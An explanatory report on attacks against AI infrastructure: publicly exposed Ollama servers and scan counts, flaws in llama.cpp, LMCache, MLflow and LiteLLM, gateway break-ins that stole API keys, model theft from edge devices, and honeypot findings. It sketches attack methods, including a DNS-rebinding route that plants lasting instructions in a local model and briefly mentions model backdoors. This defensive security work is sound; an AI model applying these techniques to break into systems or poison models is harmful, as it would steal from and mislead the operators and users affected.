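# Security risks of insecure model APIs, third-party models and models stolen from edge devices

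## What makes up an AI service, and where can it be attacked?

An AI model is a set of files. The largest holds the weights, which are learned numbers. Smaller files describe the architecture, which is the order in which a program multiplies and adds those numbers, and how to turn text or pictures into input. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. To offer it as a service, someone has to supply the files, a machine has to load them, and users need an interface for sending requests. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in all three. Companies leave interfaces open to strangers or build them badly. They take models and tools from outside suppliers without knowing what is in them. They also put weights on phones, cameras, drones and other hardware outside their control, where other people can copy them.

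### From a supplier to a server and a camera

While a supplier trains a model to answer questions about pictures, the weights, training data and training code all sit on machines that the supplier owns or rents, and the supplier decides who may log in. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief gets the weights without that expense and can then abuse the model with almost no restraint. An intruder who can change the files may do more damage than one who copies them, because everyone who later uses the model gets the changed version.

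The supplier publishes the model on a model hub, a site where anyone can download models that others have uploaded. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the best-known hub, reported 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Each model there has a version-controlled folder, which keeps a history of changes. The hub company controls the machines, while the supplier controls the folder's contents through an account and an access token (a secret string that lets a program act for the account). Attackers don't need to steal the weights of a public model, but one who steals the token may be able to swap the files under a name that people trust. An attacker without a token can still open an account and upload a malicious model. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that puts it to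 work. Downloaders therefore have to take a lot on trust.

A company downloads a copy of a model and loads it into an inference server, software such as Ollama, vLLM or llama.cpp that runs the model and answers requests to it. The weights are then on the company's disk and in the memory of its processors, along with whatever users type in. The company controls the machine, or shares control with the cloud provider that rents it out. The server receives requests at endpoints, which are network addresses that each accept one kind of request. In Ollama's example, a program sends the name of a model and the question "Why is the sky blue?" to the endpoint for generating text. Ollama's reference page, *API*, also describes endpoints for listing, copying and deleting installed models, fetching new ones and uploading stored ones. According to Ollama's documentation, the local interface requires no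 authentication, so anyone who can reach it can call these endpoints.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Anyone who finds an open host can use its computing power while the owner pays for the electricity.

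The company also buys access to larger models from outside providers. Each provider issues it an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and the account to bill. Every request includes the key, which may remain valid for a long time. Keys for Ollama's own cloud service, for example, do not expire, so a stolen one works until the owner revokes it. To avoid giving these keys to every employee and program, the company sets up an AI gateway, a service such as LiteLLM that stores the keys and passes requests to several model providers. Programs inside the company then use "virtual keys" that the gateway issues.

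This is convenient, but it puts many secrets in one place. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. The intruders searched the running service for provider keys, the gateway's master key and database logins, and sent what they found to their own server. They then used a database login to copy the records of models and virtual keys. With the provider keys, an attacker can run up bills on the company's accounts.

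The other copy of the model goes into a security camera. The camera's maker compresses the model to fit and ships it as part of the camera's software. The camera is an edge device, which is hardware that runs a model where it is used instead of in a data centre. Phones, cars and drones are edge devices too. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, explains that models run this way answer faster and the user's data can stay on the device, but memory, computing power and battery are limited.

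The maker of an edge device writes its software, but the buyer controls the hardware and may be an attacker. Much the same is true of phone apps. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can unpack an app with off-the-shelf tools and get at the model inside. They then have the model's weights and can practise attacks on a private copy.

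Cameras also hold their owners' data, which an attacker may be able to get without touching the device. In 2021, hackers got into 150,000 cameras used by customers of Verkada, a company with poor passwords and network controls. The cameras ran AI on the device, and the hackers also obtained audio recordings and Wi-Fi credentials (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026).

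### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group these harms by which of three aims they violate. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these aims the three pillars of information security. Confidentiality means that nobody sees data without permission, and a thief who copies a model's weights off a camera violates it. Integrity means that nobody changes data without permission, and an attacker who swaps a model's files on a hub violates it. Availability means that people who are entitled to use a service can use it, and a stranger who deletes the models on an open Ollama server violates it.

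A defence can serve one of these aims and do nothing for the others. Oesch and colleagues point out that a model with perfectly secret weights can still misread an adversarial image, a picture altered slightly to cause a mistake. An officially released model can still contain a backdoor, behaviour that someone trained into it to appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

These aims can also conflict. Some chips erase their keys when a sensor detects tampering, which protects confidentiality. But an attacker who can trigger the sensor may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

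### Data at rest, in transit and in use

A model file is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it crosses a network (for example, from the hub to the server or in an update to the camera), and in use when a processor computes with it in memory. IEEE's *Data Security* describes data security as covering all three states equally, but the usual tools don't cover them equally.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. It works well on a disk or a network if the key is stored safely. But an ordinary processor needs the actual numbers to do its calculations, so the weights normally sit decrypted in memory while the model runs. Oesch and colleagues warn that a maker can encrypt a model in storage and authenticate it at start-up, yet still expose its parameters at runtime. API keys have the same weakness. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active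 LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that the security company Wiz saw attackers query LiteLLM's running process for its master key. One response is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the device's ordinary operating system cannot read or change.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. According to NIST's glossary, changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so a company that knows the correct hash can check whether its download is intact. The difficulty is knowing the correct hash, because if it is on the same page as the file, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

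A digital signature deals with this. The supplier computes it from the hash and a private key that only the supplier has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. By the definition in NIST's *digital signature* entry, it provides authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, so signing a model doesn't stop anyone from reading it. OpenSSF has published a standard signature format for models, and NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues for signing models because they increasingly influence critical decisions, so users need to be able to verify where they came from. A valid signature cannot show whether the supplier's model had a backdoor from the start.

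### Which attacker, and with what budget?

A maker who calls its camera secure has said very little until it adds against whom. Oesch and colleagues describe four attacker profiles by the access that each one has:

- **A1, input and query access.** The attacker chooses inputs, such as what a camera sees, and observes the outputs that the device gives by design.
- **A2, software control.** The attacker controls an application, the operating system or a driver, outside any trusted area.
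- **A3, device capture.** The attacker holds the device, and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and try a limited amount of fault injection (disturbing the hardware so that it makes a useful mistake).
- **A4, laboratory access.** The attacker can also strip the packaging off a chip and probe its circuits directly.

The profiles are only roughly in order. Some fault attacks work from software alone, so an A2 attacker can use them, and an A3 attacker who has the device does not automatically control its TEE. Oesch and colleagues wrote the profiles for edge devices, but the first two also fit servers fairly well. A customer who can only send prompts matches A1, and the intruders in the LiteLLM gateway were close to A2.

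Access is half of the description. The other half is the attacker's budget, which for Oesch and colleagues means the number of queries or side-channel measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. (A side channel is information that leaks from how a computation runs, such as its timing or power use.)

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attack's success depended heavily on which version of the model the attacker had. Their defence, VeilNN, gives each device a differently altered version of the same model, so that an adversarial image made on one device is less likely to fool another. The attack worked on other devices 45.51% of the time when the attacker had one device's version, and 80.03% of the time when the attacker had the original model behind all the versions. Either figure alone would misrepresent how good the defence is. The number of attempts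 also matters. A rival defence that adds randomness to the network stopped at most 5.19% of attacks on the first attempt, and 0.78% when the attacker could make ten.

For money and staff, the most developed scale comes from RAND, which drew it up for the theft of weights from AI companies. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse it for the theft of research ideas:

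| Level | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal group; the level also includes insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State-sponsored group |
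| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

An attacker's level of access does not depend on their budget. A hobbyist who buys a camera has A3 access on an OC1 budget, while an intelligence agency that queries a public model has only A1 access, however much money it has. A small budget also rules out few attacks on the supplier. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and the software supply chain as feasible even for OC1, mainly because they exploit the defender's mistakes.

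A security claim should also specify the kind of attack, because defences address some kinds more than others. In the literature on edge devices that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers concern theft of intellectual property, and half of the defences address it. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no papers on defending against them.

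### How one failure leads to another

An attacker who compromises the server, the supplier or the camera can use it to reach another of the three. Files in some model formats, such as pickle, can run code when a program loads them. An attacker can therefore use a malicious file from a hub to take over the inference server that loads it and gain whatever the server has, including any keys in its memory.

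An open server can also expose model weights. Ollama's upload endpoint lets owners publish models stored on the server, but without authentication a stranger can call it too. If the company has retrained a public model on its own data, the resulting weights exist nowhere else and may be worth far more than the computing time.

An attacker who copies the model from an edge device, such as a camera, can use it to prepare attacks on every other device that runs the same model. The attacker develops an adversarial image on the stolen copy, unobserved and with unlimited attempts, and then shows it to the other cameras. Adversarial training, which trains a model on such images in advance, stopped none of the cross-device attacks in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The image may also work against the company's server, which runs the model that was compressed to make the camera's version.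 Compression changes the model somewhat, but adversarial images often work even across models with different architectures.

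## How do model servers end up open to strangers?

Model servers most often end up open to strangers because someone changed one setting, the address at which the server accepts connections. A program that waits for network connections has to tell the operating system which of the machine's addresses to use. Ollama's default is 127.0.0.1, which every computer reserves for connecting to itself, so requests to that address never leave the machine.

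Suppose a developer installs Ollama on a rented server with a powerful graphics processor and wants to use it from a laptop. The laptop cannot connect until the developer changes Ollama's address setting to 0.0.0.0, which means every IPv4 address the machine has, and restarts Ollama. Anyone else can then send requests too, because a rented server usually has a public address and Ollama's local interface requires no password. The same change often does less harm at home, since most routers drop connections from outside unless the owner forwards them. LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for open systems, reported in its February 2026 post *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* that Ollama gives no warning when an operator makes this change.

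Some operators open the server without touching that setting. Many people run Ollama in Docker, which puts a program in an isolated container with its own network. To reach the program, the operator has to "publish" its port, the number that identifies which program a connection is for. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, points out that Ollama's own Docker example publishes the port on all of the machine's addresses. The server then stays open even if the operator blocks the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw.

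*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han et al., 2025) says that Ollama is publicly reachable by default, while SentinelLABS reports that it accepts only local connections. They probably disagree because the default depends on how Ollama is installed. The ordinary installation accepts only local connections, but copying the Docker example onto a machine with a public address makes Ollama publicly reachable.

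A stranger may also reach a server that has no port open to the internet. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how one setup of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, exposed Ollama's interface to web pages that the user visits. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's responses, and they tell sites apart by name. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls which address a site's name leads to switches it to the victim's own machine after the page has loaded. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser lets the page's script talk to Ollama. The script could then plant lasting instructions in a model, and the user would get altered answers long after closing the page.

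### What can a stranger do with an open endpoint?

A visitor to an open model server can first list the installed models. When Cisco examined open Ollama servers in 2025, some of the rarer models appeared to be ones that the owners had trained or customised, and a few of the names identified the owner. The visitor can then send prompts and use the server's computing power for free. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, a term that covers any use of someone else's model server or API key without permission. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how strangers used decoy servers in this way to power hacking tools in the spring of 2026.

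Other endpoints let a visitor delete a model, or replace it with one that has the same name but different instructions, and the owner's programs will keep calling that name. The visitor can also make the server upload its models elsewhere. LeakIX found open servers with private fine-tuned models (public models that someone has trained further on their own data), and thought some of these models represented months of work. None of this takes hacking skill, because Ollama's developers built these endpoints for the owner to use.

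A stranger may also be able to spend the owner's money on Ollama's cloud service. An Ollama server's model list can include models that run in that cloud, and 79% of the open servers in a November 2026 scan by the security company Rapid7 listed at least one. If the owner has signed the server in to a cloud account, a stranger can use the account through the server. Rapid7 did not send prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in, and it found no case of successful abuse.

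The same scan is the best evidence so far that strangers do visit these servers. On 10 November, Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers. Anyone who loads or creates a model leaves an entry in the list, and KIberblick reports that 4,209 servers, or 54.8%, had entries that looked like the work of outsiders. On 3,091 of them, Rapid7 found names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, it found models that had come from a bare numerical address instead of a normal model library. Fetching a model from such an address shows whoever runs it that the server accepts commands from strangers and can make outside connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that the owners weren't checking.

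Of the 4,209 servers, 55 had entries that encoded the locations of files, including password files and cloud configurations. These entries resemble attempts to use Probllama (CVE-2024-37032), an old flaw through which a malicious model library could make Ollama write files anywhere on the server. (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.) But Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that Rapid7's read-only scan did not establish whether these servers ran a vulnerable version or whether the attackers got anything. A list without suspicious entries is also weak evidence that nobody tampered with a server, since a visitor can delete entries.

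SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk. Over 48% of the hosts in its scan with Censys advertised "tool calling", which lets a model write requests for actions such as reading a file or querying a database. This figure is easy to overinterpret because in Ollama the label describes only the model, and the program that called the model has to carry out the action. A stranger who calls an open Ollama server directly is running that program, so the action happens on the stranger's machine, not the owner's. The owner is in much more danger if an application that connects the model to company files is open too. SentinelLABS saw combinations of models typically used to search documents, and 28% of Rapid7's servers had models of that type, but in both cases the connection to real documents is a guess based on the list of models.

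### How many open servers are there?

SentinelLABS and Censys observed the 175,108 hosts 7.23 million times over 293 days, and most of the hosts appeared only intermittently. They saw 36% of them exactly once. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, turned up more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Within this persistent core, 5,000 of the more capable hosts were online 87% of the time on average. Someone looking for free computing power would care about these hosts, not the total. The total may also include some machines more than once, because 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, where home connections often change address.

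Other counts have produced very different numbers. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports a wider count by Censys, and *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports one by the company Mysterium VPN.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Number | Was access tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 15 kinds of software | 320,102, of which 155,423 Ollama | On a sample |
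| Cisco | 2025 | Ollama | 1,139 | Yes; 214 answered a prompt |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Ollama | 175,108 | Hosts returned details of their models |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama | 12,269 | Yes; no authentication |
| Censys, in Hinton | July 2026 | AI-related software | 267,915 | Exposure only |
| Mysterium VPN, in Paganini | September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 | 2% had an HTTP login barrier |
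| Rapid7, in KIberblick | November 2026 | Ollama | 7,675 | Yes; read the model lists |

Cyera, another security company, has estimated 300,000 servers, about 39 times what Rapid7 found.

Much of the gap comes from counting over different periods. In October 2025 Censys counted 164,088 servers with AI-related software of any kind, fewer than the 175,108 hosts that SentinelLABS and Censys had accumulated for Ollama alone. The Ollama total is cumulative, so it includes any host found open, even one that was open for a single afternoon and that a snapshot like the October count would almost certainly miss.

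The larger totals also include software other than model servers. Hou and colleagues included 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, programming environments that may have nothing to do with a language model, and 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a web page for chatting with a model. The July count by Censys included 113,926 servers running n8n, an office automation tool that can connect to AI models.

The search method may affect the count most. In 2025, Cisco searched for Ollama servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found 1,139, over 1,000 of them in the first ten minutes. Hou and colleagues searched the same year with FOFA, a rival search engine, and found 136 times as many. They identified software by signs such as its usual port, the title of its web page or a phrase in its response. They checked a subset by hand, but these signs can produce false matches. For example,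 one of their search terms was the page title "Jan", the name of a chat program, which could also match unrelated pages.

Decoys, which researchers set up to study attackers, also inflate the counts. Cisco noticed that many of the Ollama servers it found appeared to be running Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs. Ollama is written in Go and does not use Uvicorn, so some of these machines may have been running other software in front of Ollama, or may have been decoys. According to Ransomfeed, Rapid7 has warned that counts should exclude likely decoys.

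Other problems make the counts too low. Censys scans every public IPv4 address, but a server may be reachable only over IPv6, a newer system with far too many addresses to scan in full. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on the address ranges most likely to respond and found 281.9 million active devices at the edges of IPv6 networks. Of these, 2.5% exposed at least one of the services it looked for. Cisco would also have missed any Ollama server on an unusual port.

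Scans can also count servers that a stranger can't use right away. Cisco asked each server a trivial question with a known answer, and only 214, or 18.8%, had a working model that replied. The others accepted connections without a login but had no model loaded, so a visitor would have had to install one first. Hou and colleagues took 158 endpoints from the documentation of the 15 tools they studied and tested them only on samples of the 320,102 services.

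The counts by LeakIX and Rapid7 are probably the best guide to how many Ollama servers a stranger could use on a given day. They suggest around ten thousand, or perhaps a few times that, given the persistent core in the SentinelLABS scan. The two companies scanned differently, so the fall from 12,269 in February to 7,675 in November doesn't show that fewer servers are exposed. Censys's figures are better evidence of a trend because both come from the same company. They show exposed AI software growing by 63% in the nine months to July 2026. Over the same period, exposure of industrial control systems rose 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

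### Flaws behind settings that look safe

Even when an operator sets a server's address correctly, a software flaw can let strangers in. Each of the four kinds of flaw below lets an outsider do something different.

**Unsafe deserialization.** Large models often need several processes, some to receive requests and others to do the calculations. To pass an object between processes, the sender turns it into a string of bytes and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object (deserialization). Pickle, Python's usual format for this, can run code while the receiver is loading the object. That is tolerable if only the program's own processes can send messages. But if the receiver listens on a network address, anyone who can reach it can send a malicious object that runs commands of their choosing on the machine (remote code execution).

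In 2025 the security company Oligo traced one such mistake, which it named ShadowMQ, from Meta's code for running its Llama models to vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied the code from one project to the next. Meta had fixed its own version in 2024 (CVE-2024-50050), but that did not fix the copies.

The same kind of error appeared again in October 2026 in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results so that servers can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that attackers can exploit CVE-2026-105192 when an operator runs LMCache's multiprocess server on an address that other machines can reach. The article reported that no fix existed, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) gives the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6, which suggests that 0.5.6 fixes the flaw.

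A server can leak memory if it doesn't check the size a sender gives for a piece of data. If a file is supposed to contain 1,000 numbers but contains only ten, and the server copies 1,000 anyway, the copy will include whatever was next in memory. On a model server, that could be another user's conversation or an API key. KIberblick reports that CVE-2026-7482 lets strangers obtain the contents of Ollama's memory in versions before 0.17.1, so operators need to update to 0.17.1 or later. Keeping the server off the internet reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because colleagues with access could still obtain prompts they may not be allowed to read.

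In **server-side request forgery (SSRF)**, an outsider makes a server send requests to internal addresses that the outsider cannot reach directly. Cloud providers typically give each rented machine an internal address from which its programs can collect temporary passwords. The passwords are safe only if outsiders cannot make a program on the machine request them. CVE-2026-64849 is a flaw of this type in MLflow, a tool teams use to track experiments and store models. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that attackers were using the flaw to send requests to internal endpoints and steal credentials. A firewall around those endpoints doesn't help, because the requests come from a machine that the firewall allows.

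llama.cpp's optional RPC server lets one machine hand part of a model's calculations to another. The receiving machine gets blocks of numbers, called tensors, and should check before each copy that the destination is inside the memory set aside for it. In the affected builds, it skipped this check if the destination tensor was labelled as having no elements. An attacker could therefore write to other parts of memory, and so crash the server or run code on it. The RPC server has no authentication, so an attacker only needs to reach its port.

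*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-137567, affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released the fix, b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the problem. The flaw's severity score is 9.8 out of 10, or 9.3 on the newer version of the scale, which ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) uses. Nobody had reported an attack by late November. The flaw does not affect people who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started the RPC server. They still have reason to update, because a second flaw (CVE-2026-137057) lets anyone who can reach the main llama.cpp server hang it and use up its memory.

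### Why do the same mistakes keep coming back?

One reason is that people put experimental software to real use. llama.cpp's documentation describes its RPC server as a proof of concept, calls it "fragile and insecure" and says never to run it on an open network. According to GitHub's *GHSA-j8rj-fmpv-wcxw*, an advisory about an earlier flaw, the project's security policy doesn't count flaws in the server as vulnerabilities. That is reasonable for an experiment, but people now use the server, which was added in May 2024, to split models across machines on company networks, where an intruder who has got into any one machine may be able to reach it.

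Since then, the developers have been repairing one unchecked field at a time in a component that was never meant to receive messages from strangers. OSV's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024) records that in August 2024 they fixed a flaw that let outsiders read arbitrary memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw from April 2026, present since the first version, in which the server skipped all of its bounds checks if one field of a tensor was zero. The developers closed that gap in build b8492, but according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the fix still left other fields unchecked. The project's system automatically closed a report of this problem because of inactivity. It did the same with a report of another RPC flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* still shows no fixed version of the Debian package. The November flaw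 was the third critical one in this component in about five weeks.

ShadowMQ shows the risk of reusing code. AI projects move fast and often rely on the same basic infrastructure code, so copying it from a respected project saves time and seems safe. But a developer who copies a file doesn't automatically get later fixes, and may not know what the original developers assumed about who could connect.

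Some servers are also left open because adding a login takes extra work. Users have been asking Ollama for built-in authentication since October 2023. In 2024 a contributor supplied working code for password logins, but Ollama's founder turned it down, arguing that operators need many different kinds of authentication and that Ollama should concentrate on running models and leave logins to a separate program placed in front of it. LeakIX agrees that this works for people who do it, but says that people who just want to use a model from another machine won't set up a second program. It cites the 12,269 open servers it found as proof.

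LeakIX compares Ollama with databases that were exposed in a similar way. MongoDB once accepted connections from anywhere without a password, and in January 2017 attackers wiped over 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Its developers later changed the defaults. The comparison is a little unfair, because an ordinary Ollama installation starts out closed. But once an operator opens it, strangers can exploit any future flaw in its endpoints without a login. Many operators are also slow to install fixes. Ollama's developers fixed the Probllama flaw in version 0.1.34, in 2024, but about 1,000 of the servers that LeakIX found in February 2026 were still running a vulnerable version.

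## What do attackers do with AI gateways and stolen API keys?

An open Ollama server lets a stranger use one machine. A gateway is worth more to an attacker because it holds keys to paid accounts. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a single LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini. Clark (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that these keys often include an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit and an Anthropic key with administrator rights.

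A gateway also has to read each request to pass it on, so an intruder may be able to see the customer records or source code that employees put in their prompts. Some gateways can reach company databases, code repositories and chat systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to call outside tools. An intruder can rarely get all of this from an ordinary web server.

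Intruders can profit even after they lose control of the gateway, because stolen provider keys work without it. Clark notes that LiteLLM does not by default tie virtual keys to particular addresses, so a thief can use a stolen key from any machine that can reach the gateway.

### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described break-ins involving three kinds of AI software. In the first case, LiteLLM, the intruders probably combined two flaws.

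LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server before saving its settings. For servers that run on the gateway's own machine, the settings include the command that starts the server, and LiteLLM ran whatever command it received (CVE-2026-42271). The caller needed a valid LiteLLM key, so at first only insiders seemed able to exploit the flaw.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, was in Starlette, a Python web framework that LiteLLM uses. A web request contains the path of the endpoint the caller wants and, separately, a "Host header", which normally holds the site's name. Starlette joined the two to reconstruct the full web address without first checking the header properly, so a caller could write a header that changed which part of the address counted as the path. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's login check took the path from the reconstructed address, while the code that chose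 which endpoint to run did not. An attacker could therefore bypass the login and call the endpoint that runs commands, because the login check evaluated a different endpoint.

In *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, the security company Horizon3.ai reports confirming on 1 June that an outsider without a key can combine the two flaws to run commands on the gateway. The combination has a severity score of 10 out of 10. Operators who put off the first fix in April because they thought outsiders couldn't reach the flaw were exposed by the end of May by a mistake in another project's code. LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixes the command flaw, but INCIBE gives 1.84.0 as the version that corrects the login check, so operators need at least 1.84.0.

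Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders came in through the exposed gateway, but says only that the evidence is "consistent with" their having used this pair of flaws. Besides copying keys and database records, the intruders installed cryptocurrency mining software and deleted the scheduled tasks of rival miners. They also added their own login key to an account on the machine, which would have kept their access even after the miner was removed. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had reported similar mining in July, on a gateway connected to Amazon's service for renting models.

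The second case involved RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents and stores the API keys of the models it uses. The intruders first made the server fetch an address they chose, which showed them that the server could make outside connections. Several days later they were running code on it. They changed RAGFlow's start-up files so that hidden code loaded with the application and copied each API key as someone entered it in the settings. If the code failed to send a key out, it suppressed the error and RAGFlow kept working normally.

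Unlike copying a list of keys once, this also gives the attackers any new keys that a company enters on the same server after discovering the theft. Microsoft found no miner in this case. It has high confidence that the intruders came in through RAGFlow's exposed interface, but low confidence about which flaw they used, if any.

The third target was Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruders used CVE-2026-49869, which lets an outsider skip the login. Kestra is designed to run commands, so once inside they needed no further flaw and created a workflow that opened a command line. Kestra's container also had access to the connection that controls Docker, which the intruders used to read the settings of other containers on the machine. Operators often keep passwords and API keys in those settings. The intruders installed a miner and later used Kestra's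 own storage to save the data they had collected, which left fewer suspicious files on the disk.

### How quickly do attackers exploit a new flaw?

LiteLLM keeps its virtual keys in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 checked a caller's key by pasting its text into a database query. A caller who sent part of a query instead of a key could make the database return other records, an attack called SQL injection. The caller did not have to log in, because the mistake was in the login check.

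GitHub's advisory database listed this flaw, CVE-2026-42208, on 24 April 2026. Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours and seven minutes later. LiteLLM's developers had published their own advisory on 20 April, so the attacker may have had more than five days to prepare. The 36-hour figure matters more to most defenders, because automatic alert tools generally rely on GitHub's database.

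The attacker knew what to look for. The first requests went to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider keys and the gateway's settings, and none went to the lists of users or teams. When a lower-case table name returned nothing, the attacker tried LiteLLM's own capitalisation, which suggests they had read the code or had help from a language model. But Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards and does not call the attempt a confirmed break-in.

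According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw was added to the official list of exploited flaws on 8 May, with a deadline of 11 May for dealing with it. An organisation that waited for the listing before acting would have started 12 days after the first attempt.

Attackers tried to exploit another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, within five days of its disclosure on 10 April, according to *Proof Over Prediction* by the security company Zenity. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* reports attempts on some flaws within a day. Wiz warns that attackers often start even earlier, when a fix appears in a project's public code but the flaw has no CVE number yet. Anyone can then compare the old and new code to see what the developers fixed.

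### What have decoy servers recorded?

Much of the evidence about these attacks comes from decoy servers, or honeypots, which are hard to build well. Zenity Labs points out that attackers can harm other people through a decoy that permits too much, while one that permits too little is obviously fake and its owner learns almost nothing from it.

Wiz and Zenity both ran decoys that imitated several kinds of AI software. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers decoys that imitated Ollama. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that Pillar Security recorded on its own decoys. OffSeq summarises an experiment with a fake MCP server that required no login.

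| Study | Period | What the decoys imitated | What they recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiz | 90 days | LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Ollama and others | Methods of attack, without a total |
| Zenity | Spring 2026 | Inference servers, gateways and agents | Nearly 10,000 attempts |
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | Model servers and MCP servers | 35,000 sessions |
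| OffSeq | May to July 2026 | An MCP server | About 1,000 sources, 24 of which exploited it |

GreyNoise's total is the largest, but two IP addresses produced 80,469 of its sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. They sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, requesting more than 70 models by name to see which ones answered. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to find badly configured gateways that would pass requests on to paid models. It attributes another campaign, which tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, to security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

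Cohen and Fogel may have counted some of the same visitors as GreyNoise. One of GreyNoise's two addresses, with 30,514 sessions, is in the block of addresses that Cohen and Fogel link to Operation Bizarre Bazaar. This is not proof, because a hosting company can rent neighbouring addresses to different customers, but adding the two totals together could count some visitors twice. Not all of the 35,000 sessions belong to the operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic on Pillar's decoys came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for MCP servers.

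The MCP experiment shows most clearly how few visitors go on to do damage. Of the roughly 1,000 sources that reached the decoy, 596 used its protocol and 24 (about 2%) exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and searched the store of secrets 248 times. Four of them tried to break out of the container. Attackers later used three credentials from the decoy on a live AWS account, in two cases to call AI models. OffSeq reports that tool calls grew from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few attackers, one or two persistent ones could account for most of the increase.

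### What do the attackers try?

The decoys are better evidence of how attackers work than of how many attacks occur. Wiz saw attackers exploit the LiteLLM command flaw to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their script sent back a valid reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed, and then deleted its files while the miner kept running in memory. Other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with the one in Starlette.

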